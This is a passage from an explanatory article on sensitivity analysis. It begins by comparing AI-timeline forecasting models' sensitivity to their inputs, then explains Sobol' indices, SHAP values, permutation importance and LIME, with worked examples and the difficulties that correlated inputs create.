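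In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which METR published in February 2026, Thomas Kwa criticised the AI Futures Model's sensitivity to one input, the rate at which doublings of the time horizon become easier. He reports that this input could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. The growth of the time horizon ranks last in Tadepalli's indices. The two results are compatible because Tadepalli assumes a steady growth rate and examines only whether an explosion occurs, while the AI Futures Model uses the shape of the growth curve to set a date.

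The 21-year range comes from moving one input at a time, so it depends on the baseline values of the other inputs, as in a tornado chart. If doublings never become easier, Kwa's date is 2049. Kokotajlo made the same change with his own values for the other inputs and got 2034. When he also used a more recent doubling time of about four months, he got 2030.

Kwa's alternative model has eight inputs and doesn't use the time horizon. People work only on the research tasks that AI can't yet do, so if AI handles half the tasks, the same staff can put twice as much labour into each remaining task. The share of tasks automated rises along an S-shaped curve as computing power and software improve. The median forecast is that AI will automate 99 per cent of AI research and development in 2032.

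His sensitivity analysis sets one input to a series of values, draws the others from their distributions each time, and plots the median date, so the results do not depend on a single baseline. The two inputs that matter are how much harder each software improvement makes the next and how large an improvement it takes to raise the automated share. Neither pushes the date past 2036 by itself unless it takes an extreme value. For the second input, an extreme value would mean that raising automation from 50 to 73 per cent required a 37-fold gain in efficiency.

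The relative contribution of labour and computing power hardly affects the date, because both grow fast in the model. A modeller could therefore hold it constant without changing the date much, as long as both keep growing fast.

Kwa gives a single path for the growth of computing power and of staff, so uncertainty about them does not widen the forecast's range. A reader who added further bottlenecks to the equations got a date about two years later, and found that the assumed growth in computing power and the shape of the automation curve accounted for much of the result. One of the AI Futures modellers called the forecast implausibly confident that 99 per cent automation would come before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than his model's forecast.

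Another reader objected that removing an input that moves the date by two decades narrows the forecast without telling the forecaster anything more about AI. Kwa replied that the time horizon is a poor intermediate step, because nobody can say clearly what a horizon of several years means or how it translates into faster research. He would replace it with *uplift*, the amount by which AI already speeds up researchers, which people can measure directly. That is a good reason to change the model once the measurements exist. But in February 2026 Kwa's own range for uplift, a factor of 1.33 to 2, was still an educated guess, so the narrower forecast depended on the judgement that uplift is easier to guess than the future of the time horizon.

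The two sides largely agreed on what data to collect. Kwa suggested randomised trials of how much AI helps researchers, records of real work with coding agents, and surveys of laboratory staff. Repeating these over several years would show how quickly the automated share is rising. Kokotajlo had also written that he would prefer to extrapolate uplift if the data existed, and one of the AI Futures modellers thought uplift could plausibly become the better basis by the end of 2026. Meanwhile, they continued to revise their dates by judgement. Three months after publishing its model, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

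## How do sensitivity indices compare with feature attribution for machine-learning models?

People wrote the equations in CovidSim and in the forecasts of AI progress. In a machine-learning model, a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside f until the outputs match recorded examples. A bank might use such a model to predict from an applicant's income, debts and age whether she will repay a loan. If the bank refuses her, she will want to know which of these inputs counted against her. *Feature attribution* gives each input (called a *feature* in machine learning) a score for its part in the output. Like Sobol' indices, most attribution methods need only the model's inputs and outputs. When the inputs are independent, several of the best-known methods also use the same terms as the Sobol' decomposition.

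### Dividing one prediction among the inputs

SHAP, the most popular of these methods, applies a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how a team should divide its joint earnings when everyone knows what each smaller group of members would have earned. If v(S) is what the group S would earn and k is the number of players, the *Shapley value* of player i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! · (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

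The sum runs over every group S that leaves out player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. If the players enter a room in random order, and each receives the amount their arrival adds to the group's earnings, then the fraction in the formula is the probability that player i finds exactly the group S in the room. The Shapley value is therefore player i's average pay over all orders.

Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies four requirements, which Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, list as follows:

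- The shares add up to the total.
- Two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same share.
- A player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- If the team plays two games, each player's share of the combined earnings is the sum of the shares from each game.

Splitting the total equally would satisfy everything except the rule about players who add nothing.

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, although others had already explained predictions with Shapley values. The players are the model's inputs, and the total to be divided among them is the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. To find v(S), the analyst keeps the inputs in S at their values for this prediction, lets the others vary, averages the outputs, and subtracts the average prediction.

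Suppose a training algorithm learned the project-cost formula, Y = 2·X1 + 4·X2·X3, from records of past projects. For a project with X1 = 0.5, X2 = 1 and X3 = −1, the model predicts −3, a saving, while the average prediction is 0. The table shows what each input adds to the prediction in each of the six possible orders of the three inputs.

| Order of entry | X1 adds | X2 adds | X3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
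| X1, X2, X3 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 1 | −2 | −2 |

Knowing X2 alone doesn't change the expected cost, so whichever of X2 and X3 is added later gets the whole −4. Averaged over both orders, each gets −2, and the three SHAP values add up to −3.

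The Shapley values depend on which projects the forecast is compared with. If the analyst explains the same forecast against a single project with all three inputs at 1, whose predicted overrun is 6, the values become −1, 0 and −8. X2 gets 0 because it is 1 in both projects. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, show that the values for many comparison projects are the average of the values for each one. They count the choice of comparison points as one of two decisions that every SHAP user makes, often without noticing.

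The other decision is how many groups to evaluate. With k inputs there are 2^k groups, or more than a billion for 30 inputs, so the SHAP software usually takes a sample and estimates the values with a weighted regression. It starts with the groups that contain only one input and those that lack only one, then works towards the middle sizes. In a check with six inputs, Herren and colleagues find that the first 12 of the 62 groups, not counting the empty and full ones, give the exact answer if no interaction involves more than two inputs. An analyst usually can't know in advance whether a learned model meets this condition.

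### From SHAP values to shares of variance

For independent inputs, a SHAP value can be read off the decomposition behind the Sobol' indices. The average output with the inputs in S fixed is f0 plus every term whose inputs all belong to S. The game therefore splits into separate small games, one for each term. The term f23, for example, pays out only when both X2 and X3 are in the group. The other inputs add nothing to this game and receive nothing, while X2 and X3 add the same amount and receive half each. Adding up the small games gives, for a model with three inputs,

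SHAP value of X1 = f1 + ½·(f12 + f13) + ⅓·f123

In general, each term is split equally among its inputs. In the project-cost model, the attribution is 2·X1 for X1 and 2·X2·X3 for each of X2 and X3, which gives 1, −2 and −2 at the point above.

A SHAP value explains one prediction. To rank the inputs overall, practitioners often average the absolute SHAP values over many predictions, which gives 1 for X1 and 0.5 each for X2 and X3. Another summary connects directly to Sobol' indices. The *covariance* of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it is zero for any two different terms of the decomposition. In the covariance of X1's SHAP value with the output, each term that contains X1 therefore meets only itself, and contributes its variance divided by its number of inputs. Dividing the result by Var(Y) gives

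Cov(SHAP value of X1, Y) / Var(Y) = S1 + ½·(S12 + S13) + ⅓·S123

This is the *Shapley effect* of X1, its share when the Shapley value divides the output's variance instead of one prediction. Owen derived the formula for independent inputs in 2014, taking v(S) to be the expected reduction in variance from learning the inputs in S. Song, Nelson and Staum introduced the name in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*. They point out that first-order and total-order indices may both fail to sum to the whole variance, which Shapley effects always do. Statisticians had applied the same underlying idea to regression since 1980, averaging each input's gain in R² over all orders of adding the inputs.

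The variance of the SHAP values cannot replace the covariance. For X2, this variance is 4/9, or one seventh of Var(Y), which is half the Shapley effect because halving a term divides its variance by four.

An input's Shapley effect lies between its two Sobol' indices. The first-order index S excludes the variance due to the input's interactions, the total-order index T includes all of it, and the Shapley effect divides each interaction's variance equally among the inputs involved.

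| Measure | X1 | X2 | X3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 3/7 | 0 | 0 | 3/7 |
| Shapley effect | 3/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 1 |
| Total-order index | 3/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 11/7 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The total-effect index T ranks X2 and X3 first, while Shapley effects rank X1 first. T suits a planner who wants to know which assumption can safely be held constant. Shapley effects divide the variance into parts that add up to the whole, so they suit tasks such as allocating an insurer's safety margin among several sources of risk.

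A Shapley effect also has an interpretation in terms of research, though a less natural one. If the planners studied the three inputs in random order, they would study X2 before X3 half the time and expect it to remove none of the output variance. The other half of the time, they would already know X3 and expect X2 to remove 4/7 of the variance. The Shapley effect of X2 is the average, 2/7, which is of no use to a planner who can choose the order.

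For independent inputs, a very small Shapley effect justifies fixing an input, but an equally small T gives a stronger guarantee. The Shapley effect splits the variance from each interaction equally among the inputs involved, and an interaction can involve all k inputs, so T can be up to k times the Shapley effect. With ten inputs and a Shapley effect of 0.01, T could be as large as 0.1.

### Shuffling one input

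Leo Breiman introduced *permutation importance* in 2001 for random forests. The analyst shuffles one input's values across the rows of the data and runs the model again. The more the prediction error increases, the more the model relied on that input.

Consider first how much the output itself changes. If the inputs are independent, a row before the shuffle and the same row after it differ in one input only, like the pairs of runs in Jansen's formula for T. The same reasoning gives

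average squared change in output = 2 · Var(Y) · T_i

In the project-cost model, this is 8/3 for X1 and 32/9 for X2 and X3. Shuffling one column at a time and recording the change in the output estimates total-order indices.

Breiman's method measures the rise in prediction error, which requires the true outcomes as well as the predictions. If the model correctly predicts the average outcome for every combination of inputs, its remaining errors are noise unrelated to the shuffle, so the average squared error rises by the same 2·Var(Y)·T_i, where Y is the model's output. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) state a more general version in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*. It also covers dependent inputs, provided the analyst draws each replacement value from its distribution given the other inputs in its row.

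They also show that retraining leads to the same index. If an analyst removes X2 from the data and trains the best possible model without it, the squared error rises by Var(Y)·T_i, here 16/9. This is half the rise from shuffling, because the original model still uses X2's values, which are now wrong. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that retraining and shuffling estimate the same underlying quantity and that their practical differences come from the estimation, although textbooks often treat them as incomparable because retraining involves a second model.

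Permutation importance, which is based on the model's error, no longer agrees with the total-order index, which is based on its output, when the model is wrong. Suppose that the real overrun is only 2·X1 and that the model has learned the interaction by mistake. Its mean squared error is 16/9. Shuffling X2 leaves the false term just as large on average and still unrelated to the real overrun, so the error stays at 16/9 and the permutation importance is zero. Yet the shuffling changes the predictions by a mean square of 32/9, and X2 has a total-order index of 4/7. If the interaction were real but the model had learned it with the wrong sign, shuffling X2 would halve the error, from 64/9 to 32/9, and the importance would be negative.

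Both measurements are correct, but they serve different purposes. The change in output shows what drives the bank's decisions, because the model's output determines whether an applicant is refused, even when that output is wrong. Choosing which data to keep collecting requires the change in error.

### Curves and slopes

For independent inputs, the partial dependence curve of input i is f0 + f_i, so the variance of the curve divided by Var(Y) is the first-order index of input i.

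*LIME*, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, explains one prediction at a time. The analyst draws many points around it, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model to the results, often a weighted sum, giving the nearest points the most influence. The weights in that sum are the explanation, and near the point (0.5, 1, −1) they would be about 2 for X1, −4 for X2 and 4 for X3.

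The SHAP values there were 1, −2 and −2, so the two methods disagree about the sign for X3. LIME estimates a slope, and raising X3 from −1 would raise the cost. SHAP compares the project with the average one, and X3's current value is part of the reason this project costs less than average. If the analyst widened the neighbourhood to the whole input range and weighted all points equally, LIME would return 2, 0 and 0, the coefficients of an ordinary regression.

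### Objections to Shapley shares

Kumar and co-workers argued in 2020 that Shapley values are not well suited to explaining machine-learning models. One of their objections is that the shares must add up to the total, which forces the joint effect of interacting inputs into separate scores that may not correspond to anything the model does.

The project with a saving of 3 would have cost 4 more if X2 had been 0, but its SHAP value for X2 is −2, which a planner might take to mean that it would have cost only 2 more. For a project with X2 = 0 and X3 = 1, both inputs have a SHAP value of zero, although raising X2 to 1 would raise the cost by 4. Writing about importance scores in general, Verdinelli and Wasserman argue that the weighted average over all groups is so complicated that the size of a Shapley value has no tangible meaning. Kaur and co-workers found that many professional data scientists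 misread Shapley values.

Chen and co-workers replied that there is nothing wrong with the general approach, and that users have to work out which variety of Shapley value fits their problem. Herren and colleagues similarly urge users to make their choices openly. This answers the complaint that different versions disagree, and the right comparison can help the planner above. If the project is compared with a single project that differs only in having X2 = 0, the Shapley values are 0, −4 and 0, which is exactly the effect of changing X2. But the planner would need a new comparison for each change of interest, and the usual comparison with all the projects still splits the interaction equally.

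Another remedy is to report the interactions separately. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) extends the calculation to groups of inputs with the *Shapley–Owen value*, which measures what a group produces jointly beyond its members' separate contributions. In this project the value for X2 and X3 is −4, the whole interaction. A planner who sees this beside the individual shares of −2 and −2 can tell that they are two halves of one effect.

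For a question about a definite change, the planner should run the model with that change. Borgonovo and colleagues connect this to the extended tornado chart. When all three inputs rise from 0 to 1, the individual effects are 2, 0 and 0, the total effects are 2, 4 and 4, and the Shapley values are 2, 2 and 2. They prove that an input's Shapley value always lies between its individual and total effects if no separate or joint effect is negative. Only the Shapley values divide the total change of 6 fairly among the inputs, but they do not show that changing X2 alone would have no effect.

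### Where the two practices differ

The best-known difference is that Sobol' indices describe all the runs while SHAP values describe one, but an analyst can move between the two kinds of explanation. Borgonovo and colleagues discuss a score that uses the Shapley value to divide among the inputs the squared distance between one prediction and the average prediction. Averaging an input's scores over all predictions gives its Shapley effect times Var(Y), even when inputs are dependent.

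For the project with a saving of 3, the squared distance is 9, and the scores are −5/3 for X1 and 16/3 each for X2 and X3. X1 has a negative score because it raised the cost back towards the average. The Shapley effects don't show this, because they average the scores over all projects and are never negative. Borgonovo and colleagues call the combined approach "glocal" and give the example of an insurance premium, where the features that matter most for one customer may not matter most for the whole portfolio.

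A second difference is where the input distribution comes from. Someone analysing a simulator chooses it and has to defend the ranges, whereas someone analysing a learned model usually takes it from a data set. Using a data set seems more objective, but the distribution then depends on how the data were collected. If a bank keeps records only of customers it accepted, for example, the importance of income will reflect the range of incomes among those customers. Features in real data are also rarely independent, so shuffling one can produce combinations that were absent from the training data.

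The third difference is what the explanation is about. The analyst of a simulator wants to understand the program, and needs a separate argument to connect the program with the world. Users of a learned model often want to skip that step and learn about the world directly. Reyero Lobo and colleagues defend this aim for scientific work. They define importance by the true relationship between inputs and outcome, and use the trained model to estimate it. This is difficult because many models can predict equally well while relying on different inputs, which statisticians call the *Rashomon effect*. Reyero Lobo and colleagues cite a recent result that averaging the predictions of several such models and then calculating importance is generally better than averaging the models' importance scores.

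The methods also face different computing constraints. Herren and colleagues observe that simulators are often slow and have few inputs, while learned models are fast and may have thousands. Emulators such as Gaussian processes, which reduce the number of times a slow simulator must be run, are therefore not always practical or useful for explaining a learned model.

### One field or two?

Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* that interpreting machine-learning models is a form of sensitivity analysis. Part of their evidence is that machine-learning researchers have rediscovered older ideas. These researchers developed partial dependence in 2001, decades after Hoeffding split functions into the same kind of terms. They also compare model settings by changing one after another along a path, much like older one-at-a-time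 designs, and only recently began grouping inputs.

Scholbeck and colleagues also describe the whole machine-learning process as a chain of functions. Training turns the data and training settings into a model, and an explanation method turns the model into scores. Each function has inputs and outputs, so an analyst can apply sensitivity analysis to any of them, including the explanation method. For example, one could vary the width of LIME's neighbourhood and measure how much the explanation changes. This would be useful because a score that depends heavily on an arbitrary width deserves little trust.

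Some researchers think sensitivity analysis and machine learning can learn from each other. Sensitivity analysts have agreed on aims, such as prioritising and fixing inputs, and have matched an index to each aim. In machine learning, the method often determines what "importance" means, and scores from different methods can't be compared. Analysts of simulators also have standard routines, such as screening inputs before calculating Sobol' indices. Machine learning offers better emulators and more experience with dependent inputs.

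Scholbeck and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers should care about sensitivity analysis, although it is a less visible field, because doing so would avoid duplicated work and give credit where it is due. They accept that some ways of interpreting a model may fall outside their framework, and that neither field can show from the predictions alone that a feature causes the real outcome. Showing that would require further assumptions.

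If sensitivity analysis is the study of how outputs depend on inputs, their thesis is close to true by definition. Herren and colleagues find the connection illuminating but say its immediate practical consequences are not obvious, because the two fields work under such different constraints.

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) ran an early practical test in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, using Sobol' indices to explain why a neural network assigned an image to a class. They divided the image into regions and gave each region a number between 0 and 1, drawn from a quasi-random sequence, that set how far to fade it towards a plain colour or how much to blur it. They ran the network on many such versions, estimated each region's total-order index with Jansen's formula, and displayed the indices as a heat map of the image.

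The difference between T and S also showed that, in a picture of a lynx, the tips of the ears mattered to the network only in combination with an eye. A method that covers one region at a time can miss such effects. For example, if either eye is enough to identify a face, covering one eye changes the output little, but covering both changes it a great deal.

Fel and colleagues report explanations as good as or better than those of the best rival methods, with as little as half the network runs. Their benchmarks included the Pointing Game, which checks whether the hottest spot on the heat map lies on the object, and Deletion, which checks how fast the network's score falls as the most important regions are removed. The Pointing Game is a questionable test of explanations, because an accurate heat map would fail it if the network recognised boats by the water around them.

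Global methods usually describe a whole model, but this work uses one to explain a single prediction. The analyst chooses the input distribution rather than estimating it from data, and draws the inputs independently. The drawback is that the network has to classify half-faded pictures unlike those in its training data.

Other researchers applied more sensitivity analysis methods to machine learning at about the same time. Scholbeck and colleagues cite studies that used Morris's method to rank the features of a crop model, derivatives to rank features in a drilling model, and both Morris's method and Sobol' indices to measure how training settings affect accuracy. The genetic-marker study by van Stein and co-workers is another example. These studies support the claim that the methods can be used on machine-learning models. They are weaker evidence that the methods beat SHAP or permutation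 importance for everyday use, because few were designed to test that.

### Both methods on one simulator

Researchers who work with simulators tend to treat global indices and local attributions as complementary. In their survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) recommend first using a global analysis to find the dominant inputs and check that the model behaves like the physical system, then using local attributions to examine particular points, such as a failure, an anomaly or the best design found so far.

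The project-cost model shows why both steps are useful. X2 is tied for the largest total-order index, so the planners can't ignore it in general. But for a project with X1 = 1 and X2 = X3 = 0.1, the SHAP values are 2, 0.02 and 0.02, so its manager can attribute nearly all of the overrun to X1.

Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, apply this approach to two simulators. One calculates the performance of a hybrid-electric aircraft and always gives the same result for the same design. The other simulates how residents' choices produce segregated neighbourhoods, and its results vary randomly between runs. For each simulator, they fit emulators to a limited set of runs and apply global and local explanations to the emulators. This lets them explore many settings in seconds and helps them find nonlinear interactions.

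They warn that the usual practice of building an emulator and then explaining it has weaknesses. If the analyst doesn't separate the simulator's randomness from the emulator's error, noise can look like the effect of an input. Splitting a categorical input, such as engine type, into several yes-or-no inputs also distorts the Shapley values, because one input is then counted as several.

A single emulator can also supply both kinds of explanation exactly. Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, use a Gaussian process that is a sum of decomposition terms. Dividing each term equally among its inputs gives the Shapley values for one prediction, and dividing the terms' variances the same way gives them for the whole model. Each term is a product of one-input functions, so a recursion can add up all the groups of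 a given size without listing them. The computing time therefore grows with the square of the number of inputs instead of doubling with each new one. The local scores also have a margin of error, because a Gaussian process is uncertain between its data points.

Measures named after Shapley can divide different quantities among a model's inputs. In *Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability*, Duan and Ökten (2023) divide a total computed from the model's derivatives instead of its variance. They apply the measure to models of Ebola and HIV and to data on share prices and housing. An input's score is its average squared derivative plus half the absolute value of each average product of its derivative with another input's. In the project-cost model the scores are 4, 16/3 and 16/3, which puts X2 and X3 ahead of X1, the reverse of the Shapley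 effects. Duan and Ökten attribute differences from an older derivative measure to interactions, but the products of derivatives are not zero even for a sum such as X1 + X2, which has no interactions.

The Rashomon effect also applies to emulators, since two equally accurate emulators can give different explanations of the same simulator. Saves and colleagues therefore compare the explanations with each other and with the original simulator, and use the disagreements to decide where to add runs. An analyst with access to the simulator can resolve a disagreement by running it at the contested points, but a bank with only past loan records can't observe what would have happened to the same customers at a different income.

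## Why do the indices become hard to read when inputs are correlated?

The Sobol' decomposition assumes independent inputs, and correlation undermines it even in a model that only adds two numbers. Income, debts and age are usually correlated in a bank's loan records, and a simulator's inputs can be correlated too, for example when an analyst fits several of them to the same measurements.

### Where the decomposition breaks down

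If Y = X1 + X2, where both inputs are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, then the variance of Y is 2 + 2r. This is 3.8 at r = 0.9, because the inputs rise and fall together, and 0.2 at r = −0.9, because they nearly cancel.

The usual formulas for the terms now give an odd result. If X1 is fixed, the expected value of X2 is r·X1, so E[Y | X1] = (1 + r)·X1. This is f1, and by symmetry f2 = (1 + r)·X2. Their sum overshoots Y, so the formula for the two-input term has to correct it:

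f12 = −r·(X1 + X2)

The decomposition therefore contains an interaction term even though the program only adds. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables*, use this example to show what goes wrong with the shares. At r = 0.9 the variances of the three terms are 3.61, 3.61 and 3.08, which add up to 10.3, but Var(Y) is 3.8. The difference of −6.5 comes from the covariances between the terms, which are now correlated.

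The shares add up to 1 if each term's share is defined as its covariance with Y divided by Var(Y). Each input then has a share of (1 + r)/2, and the interaction has a share of −r. But at r = 0.9 the interaction's share is −0.9, which has no clear meaning as a share of variance.

One could also split Y into X1 and X2 with no interaction, which seems much more sensible. With independent inputs there is no such choice, because the zero-average rule and the formulas based on conditional expectations give the same terms, but with correlated inputs they give different ones. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, explain that uncorrelated terms are a consequence of independence, so an analyst cannot simply impose them when inputs are correlated. Monteiro and colleagues conclude that a Sobol' index for dependent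 inputs is no longer a percentage of variance explained.

A weaker rule can restore a unique answer under some conditions. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, require each term to be uncorrelated only with terms that use only some of its inputs. In the example this selects X1 + X2 with no interaction. Their proof of uniqueness assumes that the joint density of the inputs is always at least a fixed fraction of what it would be if any two groups of inputs were independent. Two correlated normal inputs violate this assumption, because the ratio of these densities gets arbitrarily close to zero far from the centre. The decomposition may still be unique in such cases, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Ferrere and colleagues report that there is no agreed best version when some combinations of inputs never occur.

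### Two readings of the same sum

The indices S and T themselves survive, since both are ratios of variances that exist whether or not the inputs are independent. For each input of the sum,

S = (1 + r)/2 and T = (1 − r)/2

At r = 0.9, each input has an S of 0.95 and a T of 0.05. Learning X1 removes 95 per cent of the variance because it also reveals most of X2. If the planners already know X2, learning X1 removes only the last 5 per cent. The two first-order indices add up to 1.9, although measuring both inputs can't remove more than 100 per cent of the variance.

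At r = −0.9 the values swap, so S is 0.05 and T is 0.95. If X1 turns out to be 2, then X2 is probably near −1.8 and Y near 0.2. The planners have learned a lot about both inputs, but the variance of Y has only dropped from 0.2 to 0.19. With independent inputs, a low S and a high T would mean strong interactions. Here Y is a sum, which has no interactions, and the gap T − S equals −r, so it measures the correlation.

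When inputs are correlated, T can fall below S because S measures all the output variance that X1 explains, including what it explains through its correlation with X2, while T measures only the variance that remains once X2 is known.

Correlation also makes the usual rules for fixing inputs unreliable. At r = 0.9, both inputs have a T of 0.05. If the inputs were independent, these values would mean that the pair accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance, but here it accounts for all of it. Even fixing one input is riskier than its T suggests. Setting X1 to 0 while X2 varies as before reduces the variance of the output from 3.8 to 1 and gives an average squared error of 26 per cent of Var(Y). Replacing X1 with 0.9·X2 gives an error of exactly 5 per cent, which equals T. Hart and Gremaud prove in general that T is the error of the best approximation that omits the input, so a small T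 means that the other inputs can stand in for it, but not necessarily that a constant can.

### An input that the program never uses

Suppose that a program calculates a town's heating demand from the temperature there, X1. The list of inputs also contains X2, the temperature in the next town, which the program ignores. So Y = X1, and the two temperatures have a correlation of 0.9. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* gives the indices for this case:

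| Input | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| X1, used | 1 | 0.19 |
| X2, unused | 0.81 | 0 |

The index of 0.81 is correct as a guide to prioritising but badly misleading as a description of the program. Someone who reads the thermometer in the next town can expect to remove 81 per cent of the uncertainty about heating demand, which is useful if that thermometer is easier to reach.

T2 = 0 is the better guide to the code here. But T1 is only 0.19, although X1 is the only input the program uses, and T1 approaches 0 as the correlation approaches 1. For dependent inputs, a T of zero means that one could work out the output from the other inputs, whether or not the program uses the input in question.

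### Feeding the model impossible combinations

Estimating these values of S and T from runs requires *conditional sampling*, which replaces an input's value with one that is plausible given the values of the others. The standard algorithm uses *marginal sampling*, which replaces the value without regard to the others. Its mixed tables pair the new value of X1 with an X2 from an unrelated row. Permutation importance also uses marginal sampling when it shuffles a column, as does the most common SHAP software when it fills in the inputs outside a group.

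At r = −0.9, a typical row might have X1 = 2 and X2 = −1.8, which gives Y = 0.2. If the algorithm replaces X1 with −1.5, Y becomes −3.3, more than seven standard deviations from the mean. Jansen's formula divides half the average squared change in Y, which is 1 whatever the correlation, by Var(Y), which is 0.2. The resulting "share" is five times the whole variance.

| r | Var(Y) | S | T | S, standard algorithm | T, standard algorithm |
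|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 5 |

An analyst who sees an index of 5 can tell that something is wrong. The results at r = 0.9 are more likely to mislead, because the two first-order indices add up to exactly 1, as they should for a program that only adds. The only sign of a problem is that T is smaller than S.

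*Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* (Portone, White and Hart, 2025) fits a formula with a straight-line part and a bending part to 100 noisy measurements. The measurements constrain the sum of the two parts much better than either part alone, so a steeper line has to go with less bending. After the fit, the line's slope and the typical size of the bending part have a correlation of −0.94. The total-order indices look normal before the fit, but afterwards the index for the group of inputs that control the bending is above 1. By definition, a total-order index cannot exceed 1, even for dependent inputs, so the excess almost certainly comes from the estimator, which swaps in values without conditioning on the other inputs.

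### How extrapolation distorts importance scores

With a trained model there is a further problem, because the model has learned nothing about combinations that were absent from its data. Its output there is *extrapolation*, a guess whose form depends on the type of model. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that shuffling the pregnancy column in medical data makes a model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. (A journal version followed in 2021, with Zhou as a third author.)

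They tested the effect on an output whose formula they knew, a weighted sum of ten inputs, each uniform on [0, 1], plus a little noise. The first five inputs had a weight of 1, the sixth had 0, and the last four had 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Only X1 and X2 were correlated. In each of 50 simulations they drew 2,000 rows, trained a random forest, a neural network and a linear regression, and ranked the inputs by permutation importance.

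When X1 and X2 were independent, all three models ranked the inputs correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked X1 and X2 above X3, X4 and X5, although all five have the same weight, and often above the input with a weight of 1.2. The linear regressions still ranked the inputs correctly, because a straight line fitted inside the data remains correct outside it if the true relationship is also a straight line. The bias therefore arises only with both correlated inputs and a flexible model, a very common combination. In a second test, more data removed the bias when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

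A smaller experiment shows how a forest can assign importance to an irrelevant input. The output is X1 plus noise, X2 is irrelevant, and the correlation between them is again 0.9. The 200 training points lie along the diagonal of a square, while the shuffled points fill the whole square. In an empty corner, where X1 is high and X2 is low, a decision tree has no nearby data and returns an average from one end of the diagonal or the other. Which end it uses can depend on X2, so shuffling X2 changes the predictions and X2 gets a positive score. Neural networks fail differently. A hundred networks trained on such data agreed along the diagonal but gave different predictions away from it, and these fluctuations also add to the importance scores.

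In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-input test and calculated the scores the inputs would get with a perfect model. With conditional replacement, the correct score for X1 and X2 falls from 0.1667 when they are independent to 0.0332 when their correlation is 0.9. With free shuffling, their scores stayed close to 0.1667 for the linear model and neural network, and rose for the forest.

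Only the forest's rise is clearly an extrapolation error. Freely shuffling X1 in the true formula would also give 0.1667 at any correlation, because the weight of X1 is still 1. The fivefold gap between 0.1667 and 0.0332 arises because the two values measure different things about a correct model.

Borgonovo and colleagues also trained a linear regression that included products of pairs of inputs on 506 records of Boston house prices. It predicted unseen records well, with an R² of about 0.92. Shuffling the column for land zoned for large plots gave an importance of about 220, and shuffling the crime rate gave about 95, both larger than the variance of the prices, which is about 84. When the researchers restricted the replacement values to plausible ones, the scores fell to 0.72 and 0.65.

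SHAP had the same problem with this model. For one house with a price of 8.8 and a predicted price of 6.0, the SHAP value of the property-tax rate was 448. One of the predictions used to compute that value was about −1,000.

The size of the error depends on the model and is hard to predict. The forest trained on the house prices was much less affected, probably because a forest averages prices from its training data and so can't predict −1,000. The correction is also uncertain, since a second way of restricting the replacements left the zoning score at 54, which is 75 times the result of the first.

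### What the program does, or what the inputs reveal

Researchers who agree about extrapolation still disagree about which kind of sampling is right in principle. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend marginal sampling in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a property of an object, such as an applicant's real income, from the number entered into the program. Properties may influence one another in complicated ways, but anyone can change one input number and leave the rest alone. The numbers cause the output in a simple technical sense, and marginal sampling measures the effect of changing them.

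Janzing and colleagues give the example of a program that returns X1 and ignores X2. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they are always equal. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Conditional sampling gives each input a Shapley value of 0.25, so X2 gets half the credit even though the program ignores it. Marginal sampling gives X2 a value of 0. Janzing and colleagues add that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used marginal ones only as an approximation. They argue that the marginal method is the correct one, and that efforts to improve on it made SHAP worse.

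The documentation of *shapr* (2025), a software package for conditional Shapley values, takes the opposite position. Marginal sampling evaluates the model at input combinations absent from its training data, where its output has little practical relevance, and the resulting scores can mislead when inputs are highly dependent.

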